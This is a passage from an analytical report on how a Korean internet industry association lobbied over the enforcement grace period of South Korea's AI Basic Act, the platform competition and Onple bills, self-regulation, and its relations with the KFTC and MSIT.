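Critics of delay point out that the penalties were already low. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* (2025), Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, called the Act's regulatory side largely symbolic. Min quoted MSIT documents describing the grace period as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Min also said the period would last multiple years, though MSIT had promised only at least one year.

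The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act, 35 million euros, is about 2,000 times the Korean maximum of 30 million won, though this comparison exaggerates the difference because the EU reserves its maximum for prohibited uses and the Korean Act prohibits none. Still, 30 million won is trivial for Naver or Google. The fine cannot have been the main reason large companies wanted a postponement, and removing it does little for them. They would save more from not having to redesign products or admit inspectors. A startup has more reason to fear the fine.

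Companies should therefore still get time to prepare even though the fines are low, but low fines weaken the case for a long period without fines. If a company has had a year to add a notice, it is reasonable for it to pay a small fine for leaving the notice out.

Delaying enforcement hurts the people the AI affects. Lee complains that the grace period removes the consequences of breaking the law. This matters less for victims of sexual deepfakes, which the criminal law covers, than for a job applicant rejected by a faulty hiring tool, whose case MSIT will probably not investigate. Lee recommends phasing in enforcement with higher penalties instead of extending the grace period. Companies would then at least know when they have to be ready and have more reason to prepare.

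### What other groups asked for

The Korea Software Industry Association (KOSA), a separate trade body, took a different role from the internet association. In 2025 it opened a channel for companies and civic groups to comment on the future decree. Its chairman, Cho Jun-hee, spoke of balancing safety with innovation and did not ask for a delay, according to Venture Square's *Korea Software Industry Association Opens 'AI Basic Law Subordinate Law Opinion Collection'* (2025). KOSA now runs MSIT's help desk for the Act, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

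| Group | Request on timing | Length |
|---|---|---|
| The association, February 2025 | Phase in the regulatory provisions | Two to three years |
| The association, April 2025 | Postponement | Three years |
| KOSA, 2025 | None in its announcement | – |
| Korea Startup Forum | None known | – |
| CCIA, October 2025 | Moratorium on enforcement | At least six months, preferably a year |
| BSA, December 2025 | Postpone Articles 31 to 36 | Not stated |
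| *MSIT's decision, January 2026* | *No fines and, except in extreme cases, no investigations* | *At least a year* |

Startup Alliance, which surveyed AI startups on their readiness, is a different organisation from the Korea Startup Forum, so its survey does not show what the Forum wanted.

MSIT's decision is closest to CCIA's request. CCIA had argued that companies needed time to write procedures, train staff and change products, and that about 400 pages of guidelines would not be final before December. But MSIT had already announced in September, before CCIA wrote, that there would be a year without fines, so the similarity does not prove that CCIA influenced the decision.

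None of these outcomes can be traced to the association alone. It made its request two months before Hwang's bill but got neither the postponement nor the phasing in. Lee attributes the grace period to calls from businesses, the proposal for a delay until 2029 and the EU's delays. Pressure from businesses and lawmakers fits the dates better than the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules does. BSA was still describing that postponement as a recent proposal in December 2025, three months after MSIT announced its plan.

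The association has a somewhat better claim to have influenced the rules on investigations. It had criticised the power to investigate on the basis of a complaint alone since December 2024. By April 2025 the government was considering exceptions, and the decree now lets MSIT decline to investigate when it already has enough evidence or when a complaint serves private gain or aims to obstruct officials. This meets part of Park's request. The wider pause on investigations came later, after Hwang, BSA and startups had pressed for relief. When science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said in October that the ministry was considering a pause, he cited the burden on startups, and the association's most powerful members are not startups.

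### The study group on amendments

By the summer of 2026, the debate had shifted from when the duties should start to what they should be. None of the amendments Ahn Se-jun described in August would postpone the duties.

MSIT had set up a study group of about 50 people in late March, with subgroups for academic and legal questions, industry, and civil society. In September a smaller working group began turning its discussions into draft articles, according to Lee Na-yeon's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (2026). The working group includes the subgroup heads and experts who examine the text article by article. It is also considering the Assembly's bills and newer subjects such as AI agents and robots. The National Information Society Agency, a public body, runs the work and may offer alternative versions of an article where members sharply disagree.

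It is unclear whether the association has a seat on the study group. BSA has one, and has already cited the review as a reason for further delay. In August, BSA (2026) asked MSIT not to adopt a binding notice on Article 32, which covers the safety of the most computationally demanding AI, until the study group had finished. The draft notice would require companies to report a serious accident within 24 hours of learning of it. BSA argued that companies would otherwise build reporting systems for rules that might soon change.

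That objection is fair when a notice will be in effect for only a few months, but industry could raise it whenever a law is under review, and AI laws may be under review for years. Not all industry groups want to wait. The Federation of Korean Industries has pressed MSIT to finish its notice on high-impact AI.

MSIT planned to pursue the changes in the fourth quarter of 2026. If the Assembly has not passed them by 22 January 2027, the ministry will have to extend the grace period or begin fining companies under rules it is trying to amend.

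## Platform regulation and relations with the ministries

### Two kinds of platform bill

Koreans use the name "Onple Act", short for "online platform", for most of the platform bills that the association has opposed, but Shim Seo-hyun and Kim Seung-jun of the news agency News1 distinguish two kinds. One restrains dominant platforms, and the other governs how platforms treat the merchants who sell through them. The name fits the second kind better, because its full title is the Online Platform Fairness Act.

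The KFTC announced the Platform Competition Promotion Act, the main bill of the first kind, on 19 December 2023. It would have banned designated companies from self-preferencing, which means arranging a platform to favour its owner's products. The Asia Business Daily's *Fair Trade Commission to Promote 'Platform Fair Competition Promotion Act'* gives the example of Naver Shopping using Naver Pay as its default payment method. A designated company could have avoided a penalty by proving that the practice did not significantly restrict competition, or that consumers gained more than they lost.

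| | Platform Competition Promotion Act | Onple Act (merged bill of December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | A few dominant platforms that the KFTC designates | Platforms with annual sales of at least 10 billion won, or whose merchants sell more than 100 billion won a year |
| Main rules | No self-preferencing, tying or obstructing the use of rival platforms | Commission rates and seven other items in the contract; payment within 20 days of the end of the customer's withdrawal period |
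| Position in December 2026 | Withdrawn by the KFTC in early 2024; no later version has passed | Before the Assembly's Political Affairs Committee |

The idea of designating companies survived the KFTC's withdrawal. In July 2024 the lawmaker Kim Nam-geun proposed a similar bill, according to *South Korea's New Digital Competition Bill*, from the American think tank CSIS. The government at the time preferred to amend existing competition law. Lee Jae-myung's government then took office with a pledge to pass the Onple Act, according to Bizhankook's *The Blade Pointing at Naver, Google, and Coupang*. In December 2025 Democratic Party lawmakers merged 16 bills into one.

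American objections then made both kinds of bill awkward for the government. In November 2026 Byun Sang-geun reported that the government and the ruling party were turning to the amendment on cooperation between large and small companies, which the association had opposed in August. According to Byun, they did so because this bill had drawn less attention as a trade issue. The amendment would let the small-business ministry demand documents from platforms and ask the KFTC to act on violations. Platform companies had already called it a second Onple Act.

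Kim Min-ki, a professor at KAIST's business school, has counted 72 bills on platform transactions since November 2018, spread over 27 laws and four committees. Ryu Seung-hyun reported that Kim presented the count on 3 December 2026 as a sign that regulation was piling up. However, none of the bills passed, so they added no legal duties.

### The association's campaigns since 2020

In May 2020, the association campaigned against proposed rules that would make internet companies delete and block illegally filmed material. Lawmakers wanted the rules after the "Nth Room" case, in which criminals had distributed sexual exploitation videos through the foreign messenger Telegram. The association, the Korea Venture Business Association and the Korea Startup Forum wrote to the government on 11 May and called a press conference for the next day. They warned of private censorship and said the duty would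 in practice bind only Korean companies, because officials could barely contact Telegram, according to Bu Aeri's *Are You Saying to Censor KakaoTalk Chats?*. The Assembly still passed the rules later that month.

After the KFTC sent its first Onple bill to the Assembly in January 2021, the association mostly argued about competition law. In May 2023 it called on the government and the Assembly to stop discussing 17 pending bills. MLex's *South Korea's major platforms call for halt on online platform bills* (2023) summarises its reasons: other countries were reconsidering such rules to protect their own platforms, Korean companies were vulnerable to global competitors, and existing law could deal with abuse.

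On 18 December 2023, the day before the KFTC's announcement, the association issued a joint statement against ex-ante regulation with the Korea Venture Business Association, the Korea Startup Forum, the Korea Digital Advertising Association and the Korea Online Shopping Association. The five groups form the Digital Economy Alliance, which said it spoke for 1.66 million members, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Online Platform Regulation Law, Merely a Copy-Paste of 'European-Style Regulation'*. Because those members include startups and small advertisers, the opposition looks broader than Naver or Google defending their own interests.

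The alliance said that no platform was in a position to abuse its dominance, although the KFTC had fined Google for doing so in April of the same year.

*Fair Trade Commission's Rapid Push for Platform Regulation Law*, also from The Asia Business Daily, attributes almost the same words to the American Chamber of Commerce in Korea, including a fear that the bill would stop Korean platforms from growing. That would be an odd worry for an American chamber, so the newspaper may have confused the two statements.

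The association's issue paper of January 2024 used two older laws as warnings. One was the "Tada ban", with which the Assembly stopped a ride-hailing service after taxi companies protested. The other was a 2014 law on handset subsidies. The association pointed out that LG and Pantech had since stopped making phones, leaving the market to Samsung and Apple, as *Tada Ban and DDT Law as Negative Examples* reports. Tada is a fair example of lawmakers protecting an established industry from a newcomer, but in the platform bills the association's largest members are the established companies. The handset example is weaker still, since LG sold phones worldwide and a Korean subsidy law can hardly explain its exit.

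At the association's roundtable on 23 December 2025, guest professor Kim Tae-o of Changwon University said the merged Onple bill would duplicate existing law and put Korean platforms at a disadvantage. Another guest professor, Kim Sang-jun of Ewha Womans University, objected to applying rules designed for traditional industries to platforms (The Asia Business Daily's *Industry Voices Concerns Over Renewed Onple Act*). Park Sung-ho spoke for the association directly before the September 2026 seminar. Baek Bong-sam of ZDNet Korea quotes him as saying that regulation was loosening worldwide and that South Korea should replace uniform rules with a policy to make its companies more competitive.

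### Park's case against new platform laws

Park's July 2026 ETNews article, *디지털 시대의 입법*, combines most of these arguments. Park wants regulators to punish unfair conduct rather than market power, because network effects and economies of scale make platforms grow very large very quickly.

The KFTC's bill used size to determine which companies had to obey, but the bans themselves concerned conduct, so it did not really penalise size. The association's complaint about uniform rules also supports using size as a criterion, since lawmakers need some measure of it to spare small platforms. Noh Min-seon of the Korea SMEs and Startups Institute made this point at the same forum as Kim Min-ki, warning that uniform rules could hold back small platforms and strengthen large ones. Noh proposed grading duties by transaction volume, market share and merchants' dependence on the platform.

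Shifting the burden of proof is a more serious matter. At a forum the association held in November 2022, the law professor Oh Seung-han argued that self-preferencing is not illegal in itself and that the authorities should have to show harm to competition, according to Choi Yu-ri's *Platform Regulation Raises Concerns Over Restricting Corporate Innovation and Consumer Welfare*. Another speaker, Park Se-hwan, compared self-preferencing to retailers selling their own brands. Store brands can be cheaper, and a platform's own services can be better integrated, so a presumption of harm will sometimes be wrong.

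The KFTC accepts that risk in order to act faster. The commission took seven years to penalise Google for pressing game developers to keep their games off One Store, an app store that Naver and Korean telecoms companies had set up. By the KFTC's figures, Google's share of the market rose from about 80 to 90 percent over that time. Officials have to define the market, prove dominance and show that the harm outweighs the benefits, and companies contest every step. Jo Hong-seon, the KFTC's vice chairman, said that designating platforms in advance could halve the time.

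One case cannot show that the conduct caused the whole rise in Google's share, and half of seven years is still a long time for a small competitor to wait. But the example counters Park's claim that existing competition law is enough, because a law may prohibit the right conduct while enforcement comes too late to save the company it should protect. The association could instead argue for more KFTC staff or faster procedures, but its record weakens that argument. In November 2022, Park also objected to KFTC guidelines on applying existing law to platforms, saying they might undermine self-regulation.

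The association has better evidence of duplication. In 2021 an internal review for the Assembly's science and broadcasting committee found that the KFTC's Onple bill largely reproduced the Fair Trade Act, apart from five articles (Cha Min-young, *Fair Trade Commission Stakes Everything on 'Platform Regulation', Companies Fear Double Regulation*). The committee had a rival bill, but anyone can check the finding by comparing the KFTC's bill with the Act.

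The 2025 bill adds a more useful provision, a deadline for paying merchants. In July 2024 the shopping sites Tmon and WeMakePrice stopped paying their merchants. Neither site dominated the market, so a law against abuse of dominance would have been of little use. Kim Bo-kyung's *SMEs and Small Business Owners Unite* reports that small-business groups complained in August 2021 that delay was leaving merchants in a regulatory blind spot. In September 2026 merchants' groups and the ruling party pressed for the bill again.

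Park also argues that European rules do not suit South Korea, which has strong platforms of its own in Naver and Kakao. The EU has few, so its Digital Markets Act, which binds designated "gatekeeper" companies, serves partly to check American platforms. Kang Hyoung-goo, a finance professor at Hanyang University, made the same argument independently in January 2024. The argument is a good reason to check which companies the EU's duties would affect before copying them. It does not show that dominant Korean platforms need no rules, because a merchant who depends on Naver gains nothing from its being Korean. It also does not apply to the Onple Act, which deals with contracts and payment.

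According to Park, the United Kingdom is among the countries now choosing flexible codes of conduct over rigid law. Britain's 2024 digital markets law does let the competition authority tailor requirements to each company, but those requirements are binding, and the authority can designate the companies in advance.

Park thinks lawmakers have neglected consumers more than anyone else, and says excessive ex-ante rules reduce the investment and improvements that would benefit them. Han Ki-jeong, the KFTC's chairman in January 2024, said dominant platforms were already doing consumers considerable damage. Both effects are possible, and which is larger probably depends on the rule. For example, a ban on a popular default setting may annoy users, while a payment deadline for merchants is unlikely to make an app worse.

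Kim Min-ki gave an example of how a rule can hurt the people it is meant to help. If a cap cuts the commission on a 20,000-won food order from 9.8 to 7.8 percent, the restaurant saves 400 won. If the platform then raises the restaurant's delivery charge by 500 won, the restaurant is 100 won worse off. This result depends on the platform recovering more than it lost, which competition or a cap on total charges might prevent. The commission cap is also a separate proposal from the Onple Act.

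### Self-regulation

The association has usually recommended self-regulation instead of new laws. Naver, Kakao, Coupang and other platforms began preparing voluntary measures through a joint private body in August 2022. Kakao froze or cut some commissions for small merchants, and its taxi subsidiary lowered franchise fees to 2.8 percent. Naver set up a user protection committee in September 2023, and the committee's second report covers merchants, deceptive design and AI safety.

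These measures can help merchants sooner than a law could. But a company can withdraw them when profits fall, and it decides what to measure. Companies adopted them while the threat of legislation was strong, so they are poor evidence of what platforms would do without that threat.

A recent test of self-regulation under a law on online disinformation went badly. The media regulator designated nine large services and asked them for documents on their policies and how they applied them. After two months only the discussion site DC Inside had complied, while Google, Meta, X, TikTok, Naver and Kakao had not, according to Seo Hyo-bin (2026), in *플랫폼 9곳 중 1곳만 자율규제 자료 제출*. Kim Jong-cheol, who chairs the regulator, told lawmakers that it lacked the means to compel them. The companies may have had adequate policies that they did not send, but the public cannot rely on self-regulation if nobody outside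 the company can check it.

### Reverse discrimination

The association's best example of reverse discrimination is from 2020, when crimes took place on Telegram, a foreign service beyond the authorities' reach, but the new duty fell on its Korean competitors. The claim is harder to sustain for platform bills, because American industry complains about them. It would have little reason to do so if the bills favoured foreign companies, since the association's American members would then gain on Naver and Kakao.

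On 2 November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce and four other American groups asked the US Trade Representative to respond to the Onple Act and to bills on delivery platforms, which they said discriminated against American companies. They cited a 2025 agreement between the United States and South Korea against such discrimination. In December 2025 the Trade Representative's office had cancelled a meeting on the Korea–US free trade agreement, reportedly over the platform bills.

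Both complaints can be partly true. A threshold may cover most of the large American companies in the market, while Korean officials find it harder to inspect those companies' books than Korean companies' books. But one rule cannot, on balance, cost each group more than the other. Determining which group bears the higher cost would require figures for compliance costs and fines in each, and neither side is known to have produced them.

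Coupang can be classed as either a domestic or an American platform. It does most of its business in South Korea, and the association's argument treats it as domestic. But its parent company is American, and in July 2026 the US House Judiciary Committee issued an interim report accusing South Korea of discriminating against Coupang and other American companies. The KFTC's current chairman, Ju Biung-ghi, replied that the commission applied the same standard to Coupang, Naver and the delivery app Baedal Minjok.

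The Google fine shows that enforcement against foreign companies is difficult but possible. Companies based in Korea can also resist enforcement. Coupang, which has its headquarters in Seoul, refused a KFTC inspection, and its refusal revived the Onple debate in September 2026. At the December forum, Hong A-reum, a professor at Kyung Hee University, asked whether the small-business ministry could obtain the same data from foreign platforms as from Korean ones. Her question is useful for assessing any bill, and lawmakers could address it by giving officials better powers over foreign companies.

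Korean platforms benefit from the American complaint. When Washington's objections delay a bill, Naver and Kakao avoid its obligations along with Google, even though the objections contradict their own association's argument. Heo Yoon, a trade scholar at Sogang University, told News1 that both American parties are sensitive about the bills, partly because they fear that Chinese platforms would gain. The Democrats' victory in the November midterms is therefore unlikely to change much.

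### When an AI model favours its owner's services

Self-preferencing is also an issue for both platform regulation and AI. For example, a Naver model asked where to eat in Busan might draw only on Naver's blogs and maps. On a search page, the user could scroll down to another company's reviews, but a single answer based only on Naver's services would leave them out.

Restaurant recommendations do not count as high-impact AI, so the AI Basic Act would not require Naver to explain its choice of sources. Under the Platform Competition Promotion Act, Naver would have had to justify that choice if it had been designated. Under existing law, the KFTC must first decide whether AI answers, web search and maps are one market or three, and then prove harm. If the case took as long as Google's, several new generations of AI models would be released before it ended.

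Naver could reasonably defend relying on its own blogs and maps, since it has ready access to them, might have to pay for anyone else's, and may well find the best answers about Korean restaurants there. Google could build a similar service on its own maps and videos, so a fair ban would have to cover both companies. The Onple Act would raise another difficulty, because it would require merchants' contracts to include the platform's criteria for displaying products. Platforms objected to this even for ordinary search, and in 2021 compared it to making popular restaurants publish their recipes (Joo Sang-don, *Fair Trade Commission Emphasizes the Necessity of 'Disclosing Search Criteria'*). A company that uses a language model may be unable to state the model's criteria precisely.

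Speakers at the September 2026 seminar argued that AI justified lighter rules. According to Byun's report, they said that platforms now need enormous investment and that Google's market value had grown from 27 to 175 times Naver's. No platform bill had passed in that time, so the bills' duties cannot have widened the gap. The gap does suggest that Naver would find it harder than Google to absorb the cost of a rule that applied to both.

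### The KFTC and MSIT

The association has dealt with the KFTC mainly as an opponent. In March 2021 the organisers of an Assembly forum supporting the KFTC's Onple bill did not include the association, and did not separately invite MSIT or the Korea Communications Commission (KCC), then the media and telecoms regulator. MSIT's minister at the time, Choi Ki-young, criticised the growing number of platform laws and said the agencies had agreed on minimum regulation.

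MSIT and the KCC later prepared a bill to support self-regulation, and the cabinet approved the bill in November 2023. The KFTC went ahead with its plan to designate companies. Officials from the three bodies met on 18 December but did not reach agreement.

In September 2026 MSIT's second vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, attended the association's seminar, where speakers asked the ministry to coordinate platform policy across government. The announced panel included the head of MSIT's platform team, a Naver researcher and the association's secretary-general, but nobody from the KFTC. Two months earlier MSIT had brought platform and AI companies together to discuss what happens when a supplier changes or withdraws a model that a service depends on, and was considering self-regulation for that issue too, according to Park Su-hyung of ZDNet Korea.

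The association and MSIT still disagree at times. In 2020 the association challenged MSIT over a bill to include private data centres in the state's disaster planning. MSIT also started the AI Basic Act's duties on time, despite Park's request for a delay. MSIT itself surveys platforms, as do the KFTC and the financial authorities, so industry's complaint about a further survey by the small-business ministry has some merit. That ministry told the December forum that it was discussing common questions and shared results with the other agencies.

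A vice minister's attendance is weak evidence that the association influences MSIT. Stronger evidence would be MSIT changing its position after the association asked it to, but there is no known case of this on platform bills. Shared aims better explain why MSIT and the association agree. MSIT's job includes building up the digital industry, while the KFTC's is to police it, so officials at the two agencies would probably disagree about these bills even if the association did not exist.

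Rivalry between agencies also matters. In 2021 the KCC opposed the KFTC's bill while promoting its own, which also imposed duties on large platforms. The two agencies also disagreed about whether a shopping platform counted as a telecoms business, which would have put it under the KCC's law. An agency can therefore resist the KFTC because it wants to regulate platforms itself. MSIT had a similar interest in September 2026, since a coordinating role would give it more say over the KFTC's plans. The association was useful to MSIT because it is less awkward for companies and professors to recommend more authority for a ministry than for the ministry to do so itself.
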